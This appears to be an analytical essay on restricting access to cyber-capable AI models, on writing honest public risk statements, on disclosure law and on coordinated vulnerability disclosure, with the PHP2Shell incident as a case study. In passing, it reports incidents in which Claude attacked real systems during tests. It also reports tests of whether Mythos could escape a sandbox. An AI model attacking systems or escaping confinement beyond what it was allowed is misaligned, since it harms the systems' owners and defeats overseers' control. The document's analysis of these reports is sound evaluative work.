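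The rule can also mislead analysts who compare a restriction only with doing nothing. Suppose refusals would prevent 25 per cent of the harm at a cost of $0.1 billion, while staged access would prevent 40 per cent at a cost of $0.5 billion. Refusals are worthwhile if p exceeds 4 per cent. Staged access would prevent a further 15 per cent of the harm for an extra $0.4 billion, which is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 27 per cent. Refusals are therefore the best choice when p is between 4 and 27 per cent. The same reasoning could explain why it was reasonable to withhold Mythos Preview in April and release Fable 5 in June. The danger remained, but if the new safeguards worked, withholding Fable 5 would have prevented much less additional harm.

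Delaying the decision has value when it brings better information. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 18 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, so in the original example the rule favours release. If a delay would reveal the true figure, the developer could release the model at 2 per cent and restrict access at 18 per cent. At 18 per cent, restriction prevents $720 million of expected harm at a cost of $500 million, a gain of $220 million. Since this case has a 50 per cent chance, the information is worth up to $110 million. It is worth most to developers of open-weight models, because developers of closed models can release them, watch what happens and withdraw them. However, a delay may not produce the information needed, since two weeks of testing can reveal more about a model's capabilities but very little about how criminals will use it.

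Nobody knows p well enough to apply the rule mechanically. If experts' estimates run from 5 to 30 per cent and the break-even point is 12.5 per cent, restricting access is justified under some estimates but not others. The rule is more useful for identifying which disagreements would change the decision.

When a developer restricts a model, it bears most of the lost sales, but other people would bear most of the harm from a wider release. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore restrict too little. Restricting a model can also bring publicity, which gives the company a reason to restrict more. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

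### Time to repair, and releases that cannot be undone

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws, which attackers then can't exploit whatever model they use later. By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among those partners, thought in April that the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

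Critics can answer that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, as Anthropic says. A useful figure is the share of serious flaws that software makers have fixed and users have patched by the time an equivalent model appears. A high share would mean the head start worked. If the share were low and rivals were still far behind, a longer restriction would be justified. If rivals were close, that would be a reason to spend money on repairs instead of more searching.

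Restricting access also lets a developer change its decision later. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived, but a developer that publishes weights too early cannot recall them. Releasing a model too late, by comparison, deprives defenders of some months of use. This is a strong argument for restricting a model that is well ahead of anything attackers can download. It is weaker for a model that only matches existing open models, because withholding it prevents little when attackers can already download an equivalent.

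### Who gets to defend themselves

Staged access leaves out most defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. After its June expansion, Project Glasswing had roughly 200 partners, or at most one for every thousand that Anthropic expects to need these tools. The Frontier Model Forum says that smaller organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting.

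Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without using Mythos. This is a good answer for flaws in widely used software, but the partners' fixes do not help a small company that has misconfigured a server or left a password in its own code.

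OpenAI offered an alternative in April. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI planned to use objective criteria and largely automatic identity checks, and to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But it first released the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted users, and in September it gave Astra's advanced functions to a small group of testers. As OpenAI's models became more capable, its practice moved closer to Anthropic's.

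Identity checks also exclude people. OpenAI warned that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who do not let it keep records of their requests. The records help OpenAI detect misuse, but a security firm that handles a client's secrets may have promised the client that no such records would be kept.

Staged access can also give the chosen firms a commercial advantage. A security company with the model can find flaws that its competitors cannot, and advertise the fact. The developer can reduce this advantage by publishing its selection criteria, admitting competitors on equal terms and requiring the chosen firms to share what they find. Excluded firms would have a stronger complaint if applicants who met the criteria waited months for an answer, or if the chosen firms won customers with findings they had not shared. To weigh fairness against safety, the developer should publish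 how many applicants it rejected, how large they were and where they were based. If few vetted users misuse the model and many legitimate defenders are still waiting, the developer should widen access.

### Leaks and equivalents

A restriction prevents less harm if unauthorized people get access anyway. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that a handful of people in a private online chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later but had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

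David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible in general, but this leak reportedly happened through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. Nobody has published evidence of that, but if a chat group could get in, a state probably could have too.

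A leak to a few people is still very different from a release to millions, because most criminals do not get the model and the developer can cut off access once it notices. How much a leak should change the decision depends on who causes the harm. A restriction that states can evade may still be worthwhile if most of H comes from criminal groups. But if most of it comes from states, one confirmed theft could remove nearly all of the restriction's benefit, while defenders outside the programme would still lack access.

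The arrival of equivalent models weakens a restriction in the same way, but more predictably. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits. One company's result on one test doesn't show that many companies have such models, but anyone who had planned on six months would have overestimated the time available.

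Supporters of restriction can fairly argue that even a few months of restriction are useful if they come before attackers' first attempts. A developer should therefore restrict a model for a stated period and review the decision early if an open model matches it on several tests that neither developer designed. Evidence that criminals were still using weaker models would support keeping the restriction, because it would mean the open equivalent had not yet reached the people the restriction was meant to stop.

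## Writing the public statement about a model

A developer should publicly explain its decision, whether it restricts a model or releases one and calls it safe. Security teams, legislators and journalists act on these statements, usually without access to the model, so they need enough detail to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists six things that a test for dangerous capabilities should establish. The list was written for evaluators, but readers can also use it to question a public statement. Anthropic's publications of 7 April 2026 on Mythos Preview make a good test case. *Project Glasswing* (2026) was the main announcement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical details, and Anthropic also published a system card, a long report on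 the model's tests. The CSIS list came out months later, so a gap in the right-hand column doesn't mean that Anthropic broke a commitment.

| What CSIS wants established | Anthropic's answer on 7 April |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and its threshold | Fallout for economies, public safety and national security that "could be severe", with no threshold |
| The attacker, and what they already have | Engineers without security training got a working exploit overnight; no separate estimate for criminal groups or states |
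| The obstacle the model removes | The scarcity of people who can find and exploit flaws |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or skill | One exploit took under a day and under $2,000; such work had taken skilled researchers days to weeks |
| The human work and physical limits that remain | Almost no human steering during searches; no active defenders on the simulated networks |
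| Any benefit to defenders | Defenders should gain more in the long run, but attackers might gain more at first |

The first row is a claim about impact and the vaguest of the six. "Could be severe" fits a 1 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance equally well, and no later event could prove it wrong. Anthropic put the current cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year but did not estimate how much Mythos might add. Its claim about capability, that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, was bolder and easier to test. A statement should make clear which of its sentences are about capability, uplift or impact, because readers will otherwise take evidence of capability as evidence of impact.

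The statement should also connect the decision to a particular finding. Anthropic did this more clearly six weeks later in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which explained that the greatest worry had been Mythos's ability to both turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack. This gave people who disagreed with the restriction a specific claim to dispute.

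### Reporting the tests

The number of attempts can change what a success means. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, and it gained full control of ten programs, or about one success in 700 runs. To judge this seemingly low rate, readers also need to know that runs are cheap to repeat and that the older Opus 4.6 had no such success in the same test.

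The statement should also give the cost of the whole search, not just of the run that succeeded. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. A headline about a $50 zero-day would have been accurate for that run but would have understated the cost of the search by a factor of up to 400.

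Many trials can also provide little independent evidence. In a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox and other protections, Mythos built working exploits in 181 of 250 trials. The trials started from 50 groups of known crashes, but Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, the success rate fell from 72.4 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, in which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer reads the results from a chart in the system card.

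Ottenheimer concludes that Mythos was then indistinguishable from the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disagrees, reporting that Mythos still did better than its earlier models and could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. Mythos was therefore an advance, but 72.4 per cent was a poor guide to how it would do with an arbitrary set of flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave the 181 successes and disclosed the missing sandbox in a footnote. The lower rate should have appeared beside the higher one, in the same sentence if possible.

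The phrase "without human help" also needs explaining. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability and then left it alone. But people had chosen the programs, built the software that ran many copies of the model, and hired contractors to check the most serious reports. An attacker would also have to do the first two jobs, but could skip the third and just try the exploits. A statement that lists these jobs separately lets readers work out how much skill an attacker still needs.

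Failures and untested conditions are as informative as successes. According to the system card, Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software and did not finish the attack on industrial equipment. The card also says the results are too low because the computing budget was limited. The Glasswing announcement left out both the failures and this caveat, so anyone who read only the announcement missed reasons to adjust the claim downward and upward.

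Finally, a statement should say when the next one will come. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. Its statement would have been better still if it had named a result that would make the company loosen or tighten access.

### The critics and the replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools. She also argued that withholding the model, without even a limited release for independent evaluation, served the company's "safety first" image while making its claims harder to validate. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus relayed a security specialist's complaint that the test conditions and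 the role of humans were unclear. Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint", but thought governments should oversee releases because outsiders could not separate real concern from marketing.

flyingpenguin adds that Anthropic's three documents mostly cited one another, and that six days after the launch no partner had publicly confirmed a specific finding. Apart from $4 million in donations, Anthropic's financial commitment consisted of credits for using its own product.

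Anthropic partly addressed the question of false positives. Most of the flaws it described were errors in how programs handle memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. Human contractors had also reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues inferred that "if these results hold", the unreviewed findings would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

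Tom's Hardware complained in a headline that the claim of "thousands" relied on just 198 manual reviews. That many would be enough if Anthropic had picked the reports at random, because the 95% interval for exact agreement on severity would be about 84 to 93 per cent. But Anthropic was sending the most severe reports to its reviewers first, and the model may be more reliable on those than on the rest. Agreement on severity also doesn't measure the share of reports that turn out to be false alarms.

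Khlaaf's point about existing tools is harder to answer. Anthropic noted that automated testing had run one faulty line of code in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. The example shows that Mythos can find a flaw that such tools missed. But Anthropic chose it because Mythos succeeded, and a fair comparison would also count the flaws that the tools find and Mythos misses.

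Anthropic answered the charge that nobody could check its findings mainly by saying that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing them would have helped attackers. It instead published a cryptographic hash of several reports, a short string computed from a document that lets Anthropic prove later that it already had the document in April. Carlini and colleagues admit that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains. Anthropic's reply justifies withholding the details of the flaws, but not the rates Khlaaf asked for, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that, say, 12 per cent of reports were false alarms.

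Anthropic has a commercial motive to warn of severe consequences, but so do others. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology says that security chiefs and vendors have a rational incentive to point to severe consequences, even if they privately expect much less. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, observes that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". However, thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would quickly have backfired, since the world's biggest technology firms were taking part. That argument applies to the claim that the flaws existed, which the partners could check, but not to the warning that the consequences "could be severe", which is too vague to backfire.

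The best reply came from an outside body, AISI, which had tested the model on networks without active defenders and called it "a step up over previous frontier models". The tests supported the claim of a large advance in attack skills, but they did not cover the thousands of flaws or the forecast of severe fallout.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport proposed that readers should, for now, "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim. Readers who followed this rule would have dismissed both the capability claim, which AISI's results largely supported, and the impact claim, which had little evidence behind it. Readers do better to judge each claim separately, and to discount it more the harder it would be for someone outside the company to show that it was false.

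### Reassurances that say too little

False reassurance can do as much damage as the exaggeration critics mostly look for, because people who are reassured postpone repairs. The most common example is "We have seen no evidence of misuse." Suppose a developer has a million accounts, reviews 1,000 of them at random and finds no misuse. By a standard rule of thumb, when n checks find no cases, the upper 95% limit for the rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.3%, or 3,000 misused accounts. If the reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they see, the limit is 6,000. The statement would still be literally true if nobody had reviewed any accounts. A developer should therefore report how many accounts it checked, how it chose them and what kinds of misuse it could have recognised.

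A journalist can also make a careful statement falsely reassuring by shortening it. AISI, which had not tested Mythos against strong defences, wrote in April that it could not "say for sure whether" the model could attack well-defended systems (quoted by flyingpenguin). Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The article reported a failure where there had been no test, which could have wrongly reassured a bank with good defences.

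"Cannot rule out" causes the opposite mistake, since many people take it to mean that the model has the capability. In February, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High level for cybersecurity, but could not rule it out. A press release would have sounded reassuring if it gave only the first fact and alarming if it gave only the second. "Cannot rule out" also fits almost any probability, whether 5 per cent or 80.

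A clearer version states the result, the belief and the action in separate sentences: "The model passed all three of our screening tests. We think there is a 30 per cent chance that it meets the threshold. We are applying the stricter safeguards because wrongly leaving them off would do much more harm than wrongly applying them." (The 30 per cent figure is invented.) A reader can then accept the precaution without concluding that the company has found the model to be dangerous.

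### Probabilities in words and numbers

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

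This is good evidence for putting a range next to a test score, but weaker evidence for doing the same with forecasts of harm, because the experiments used official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. They don't show how people would react to a range as wide as "between zero and $2 billion a year". Still, the finding removes one common excuse for giving a single figure.

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with the ambiguity of probability words. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the deputy head of their office, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Agencies now attach fixed ranges to their probability words.

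| US intelligence agencies | Chance | UK intelligence assessments | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

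Probability words with fixed meanings help only readers who know the scale. Budescu and colleagues studied the similar scale used by the UN's climate panel. People read its words as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and understood them better when the numbers were printed alongside. A public statement should therefore give both the word and the number.

The American rules also forbid analysts to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, and confidence is how good the evidence for the estimated likelihood is. A public statement might read, "Break-ins will likely increase (55–80 per cent). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we have no data on how fast criminals adopt new models." Without the second sentence, readers could not tell whether the estimate was well supported or a guess.

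A probability should also be stated as a number with a unit, such as "per session" or "per year". In an account of incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic judged such behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". On the American scale, "unlikely" means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent. Anthropic surely meant something far lower, presumably a small chance per session. But if a model runs ten million sessions a day, even a one-in-a-million chance per session would produce an average of ten cases a day.

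### Different texts for different readers

Maintainers need to know which version of their software has the flaw and how to reproduce it. Officials need to know which essential services depend on that software, and most other people only need to know whether to do anything. The developer can keep the texts for these groups consistent by writing them all from one dated record of claims, each with its figure, test conditions and evidence. A text may leave out details, but all of them should use the same figures and probability words, and every correction should go to all three groups.

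Small differences between a company's documents can make readers suspicious. Ottenheimer noticed that the claim of "thousands" of flaws appeared in Anthropic's announcement and technical post, but not in the cyber section of the system card. He wrongly inferred that the company's researchers had declined to put their names to the number. Carlini and more than 20 colleagues had signed the technical post. One sentence in the card giving the figure and pointing to the post would have prevented the misunderstanding.

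Even a short statement must keep some details. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of US Cyber Command, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was an internal exercise, in which the National Security Agency reportedly used the model to probe its own networks. The Economist quoted the remark accurately, but social media users presented the quotation as news of a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. Adding "in authorised tests" would have prevented the worst misreading. When shortening a claim, a writer can keep any detail whose removal would change how readers act.

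### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about their management of that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

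The duty covers only some cybersecurity risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A false statement about how much a model helps human criminals commit thousands of small extortions would probably fall outside the duty, although general laws against deceiving customers and investors might still apply.

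The wording could also encourage vagueness, because a prosecutor can disprove "12 per cent" more easily than "could be severe". The good-faith exception works against this, because a developer that recorded its tests, estimate and reasons can more easily show that a wrong forecast was reasonable at the time than one that published only vague descriptions.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Developers may remove details to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A statement on a restricted model could usefully do the same.

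In the European Union, the main reader is a regulator. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they put one of the most capable models on the market. The report describes the model, the developer's assessment of serious risks (including cyberattacks) and its reasons for considering them acceptable. Signatories publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine a company that answers its requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

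New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so descriptions of the bill as first passed are unreliable. Because the deadline is short, developers will often report an incident before they have fully investigated it. The first report should mark which facts are provisional, so that a later correction does not look like an admission that the developer misled the state.

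### What outside evaluators can vouch for

An evaluator can vouch only for what a particular version of a model did in particular tests, which is less than companies sometimes imply when they mention external testing. The external results in the Mythos system card, for example, came from an early snapshot, and the testing partners later received a stronger version. Anthropic did not name the testers in the card's cyber section, so readers could not compare its account with AISI's until AISI published its own report.

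An evaluator usually cannot confirm how many flaws the developer has found, how well the safeguards will work with millions of users, or what criminals will do. Evaluators make their reports more useful by disclosing who chose the tests, how long they had the model, who paid, and whether the developer could change or block publication. CSIS wants such evaluations repeated, including after any material change in a model's performance, because a single test before release goes out of date.

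Evaluators could have settled part of the April dispute without revealing any flaws. If a company claims 3,000 serious vulnerabilities, an outside laboratory could pick 50 of the reports at random and examine them in confidence. If it confirmed 45, the 95% interval for the share of genuine reports would be about 78 to 97 per cent, or roughly 2,350 to 2,900 real flaws. The laboratory could publish that range the same week and keep each flaw secret until the software's maintainer had fixed it. The laboratory has to choose the sample itself, because the company could pick its best reports.

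### A worked example

Suppose a developer writes the following about an invented model called Kestrel:

> Kestrel has unprecedented hacking abilities and could pose a serious threat to critical infrastructure. We have seen no evidence of misuse, and access will remain limited for now.

A precise version, also with invented figures, might read:

> In March we tested version 2.1 of Kestrel on a simulated company network with no active defenders. With safeguards off and a computing budget of $500 per attempt, it completed the attack in 12 of 40 attempts (95% interval 17 to 47 per cent). Our previous model succeeded in 2 of 40 and the best open-weight model in 1 of 40. An engineer set up each run but did not help during it. When Kestrel searched real software, 20 of 100 randomly chosen reports from it were false alarms. We have not tested it on monitored networks or industrial equipment. We think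 it likely (55 to 80 per cent) that criminal groups with unrestricted access would break into more companies within a year than they otherwise would. We have low confidence in that estimate because we do not know how fast they would adopt the model. We checked 1,000 of our 20,000 trial accounts at random and found no misuse, which is consistent with up to about 60 misused accounts. Until 30 June only vetted defenders will have access. We will publish new results by then, and will review the decision sooner if an open-weight model matches Kestrel on these tests.

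| Original words | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "unprecedented" | Scores for the previous model and the best open-weight model | Readers can see the lead over what the company already sold and over what attackers can download |
| "hacking abilities" | One task, one version, a budget and the state of the safeguards | Another laboratory could repeat the test, and nobody will assume that the public version behaves the same way |
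| (no figures) | Successes, attempts and an interval | 12 of 40 is clearly better than 2 of 40, but the true rate could be under a fifth or nearly a half |
| (nothing on people) | What the engineer did | An attacker would still need someone able to set up the run |
| (nothing on errors) | The share of false alarms | Defenders can plan how much checking time they will need |
| "a serious threat to critical infrastructure" | Deleted, with a note that nobody tested industrial equipment | The company had no evidence for it |
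| "could" | A forecast with a probability, a period and a separate level of confidence | Someone can compare the forecast with events a year later |
| "no evidence of misuse" | The number of accounts checked and the most misuse that could have gone unseen | Readers learn how hard the company looked |
| "for now" | A date and an event that would bring the review forward | Excluded defenders know when to expect an answer |

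The new version is several times as long, but most news reports will use only one sentence of it. The developer can supply that sentence itself: "In a test without active defenders, Kestrel completed an attack on a simulated company network in 12 of 40 attempts." This leaves out most of the detail but keeps the lack of active defenders, which readers would otherwise get wrong.

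## Announcing vulnerabilities that a model has found

When a company says its model has found thousands of serious flaws, outsiders can fully check the claim only by seeing the flaws. But publishing the details would also help attackers, at least until users have installed fixes. Security researchers faced this problem long before AI, and their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers about a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or an agreed period.

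### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder first checks that the flaw is real, then sends the maintainers a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainers confirm the flaw, judge how severe it is, and write and test a fix. They also reserve a CVE number and agree on a publication date with the finder. Many users get their software from a distributor or hosting company, so maintainers often send these suppliers the fix early, under an embargo (a promise to publish nothing before the agreed date). On that date, the maintainers publish a short advisory and release the fix, which users start installing. The finder usually publishes a full technical account last.

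The agreed period, customarily 90 days, stops maintainers from delaying action on a report indefinitely. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* also allows the company, in certain circumstances, to tell national response teams, the US agency CISA or the public about a vulnerability without the maintainer's consent.

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the process is not legally binding and works only because the participants want it to, so each extra participant adds to the risk of a leak. If each organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten organisations and about 40 per cent with 50.

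### Proof without details

A company can offer partial proof while the flaws are still secret. Anthropic used all four of the methods below for Mythos Preview.

| Method | Anthropic's use of it | What readers still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers without details | An estimate of thousands of serious flaws | That the flaws exist |
| Cryptographic commitments | Hashes of several unpublished reports | That the reports describe real flaws |
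| Confirmation by maintainers | Mozilla's account of 271 flaws in Firefox | How much people helped the model |
| Scheduled reports | A promise to report within 90 days | Everything, until the report appears |

A commitment lets a company prove later that it had already written a report, without revealing the report before the vulnerability is fixed. The company adds a long random number to the report and publishes only a hash of the two together. Nobody can feasibly work out the report from the hash, or write a different report that produces the same hash. The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the wording of a short report and testing each guess against the hash. After the fix, the company publishes the report and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

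A company could still cheat by publishing hashes of 500 doubtful reports and revealing only the 50 that turned out to be right. Its claims would be more convincing if it published hashes for a numbered list of all its reports, stated the list's length, and revealed every report by a fixed date, including the false alarms. Even then, the hashes would not show whether a model or a person had found the flaws.

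Confirmation by maintainers is the strongest of the four, because they can reproduce a flaw and have little reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. It also helps with the other weakness of announced totals, which usually count findings whether or not maintainers have confirmed them. Anthropic's June total of more than 10,000 serious flaws, for example, does not show how many the maintainers had confirmed or fixed. These numbers can differ widely. In its first five days, OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which looks for flaws in open-source software, found hundreds of issues but led to only dozens of accepted patches, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A useful progress report would give separate counts of flaws found, reported, confirmed and fixed, and of fixes released to users.

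### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Anyone can see what was wrong with a program by comparing its old and new versions. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* says attackers routinely do this within hours of a release. In open-source projects, a fix may even appear in the public code before users receive a version that contains it.

Anthropic studied 18 Firefox patches in 2026 and found a median of 19 days from fix to release. Epoch AI's fastest attack built from a public Firefox fix took 12 hours. An attacker that fast would have had more than 18 days left before a typical release. Eighteen patches to one browser don't show how long other projects take, but together the results are a good reason to keep a serious fix private until its release, and not to treat a flaw as dealt with just because the fix is in the code.

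### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that, under some conditions, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP maintainers kept their fix private, but information about it still got out.

A developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Nobody knew of a way to attack it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, has since admitted a "structural failure" in its decision-making and resources.

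On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools at the Foundation's request. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Another security firm, Wiz, reported another route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported a further one on 18 September. Calif and OpenAI worked in the same programme, so their findings were not fully independent. But Wiz used its own models, according to Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, in the Indian Express. If separate groups found the same weakness within two weeks, a capable attacker might have found it too.

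Headlines credited the discovery to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, security consultant Daniel Card gives people more of the credit, saying that a human decided where to look. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) contrasts two weeks of AI-assisted work with the two years that a bug had stumped developers. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the developers had put the problem aside for long stretches.

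The fix took about ten weeks, partly because it changed the core of PHP. OpenAI coordinated the work with the PHP developers, Calif, Wiz, Cloudflare, CISA and the White House, according to the Russian article *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026). The group planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
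| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on a forum and social media, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project publishes an advance notice and moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest of several demonstration exploits that Amazon found that day appears |
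| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on protection for its customers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with early access to the fix, releases it publicly |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes |

The PHP Foundation's account, relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), gives the times of the leak, the notice, the video and the two releases. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement, and The Vanguard's *PHP2Shell: AI made old PHP bugs exploitable* (2026) gives Cloudflare's timing.

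Some press accounts give a different order of events. Sundararajan writes that details of the exploit leaked well before the patch and that OpenAI's post the same day set off a race to fix the flaws. According to the Foundation, only the CVE numbers and some wrong information leaked at first, but this was enough to make the Foundation change the date. OpenAI's announcement is dated 21 October, and Tom's Hardware reports that in it OpenAI told sites they could now upgrade safely. This suggests that OpenAI published it with the patch or afterwards, although the reports don't give the hour. If so, the post publicized the flaws further but did not start the emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* also treats the forum post's date of 22 October as a mistake, though it was the date originally planned.

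The forum user later apologised. He said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. If he is right, people left out the warning's most important condition, the embargo, as they passed it on. Security teams have a standard set of labels for marking who may see a message, the Traffic Light Protocol, but the labels help only if people keep them on the message when they forward it.

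Chainguard chose to release the fix early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers and made the fix available to everyone rather than only to customers. The Foundation accused the company of letting attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for theirs. Lorenc's decision was partly justified, because demonstration exploits had been circulating for more than five hours and secrecy was protecting users less and less. But it would have been better to press the whole group to release early. *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the PHP team had publicly reserved the right to do that if details leaked.

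### Millions of attempts and few confirmed break-ins

The British and American authorities told owners who could not patch to take their sites offline. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Dutch government services, the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried the agency's advice on the flaws, and parts of Wikipedia also went offline.

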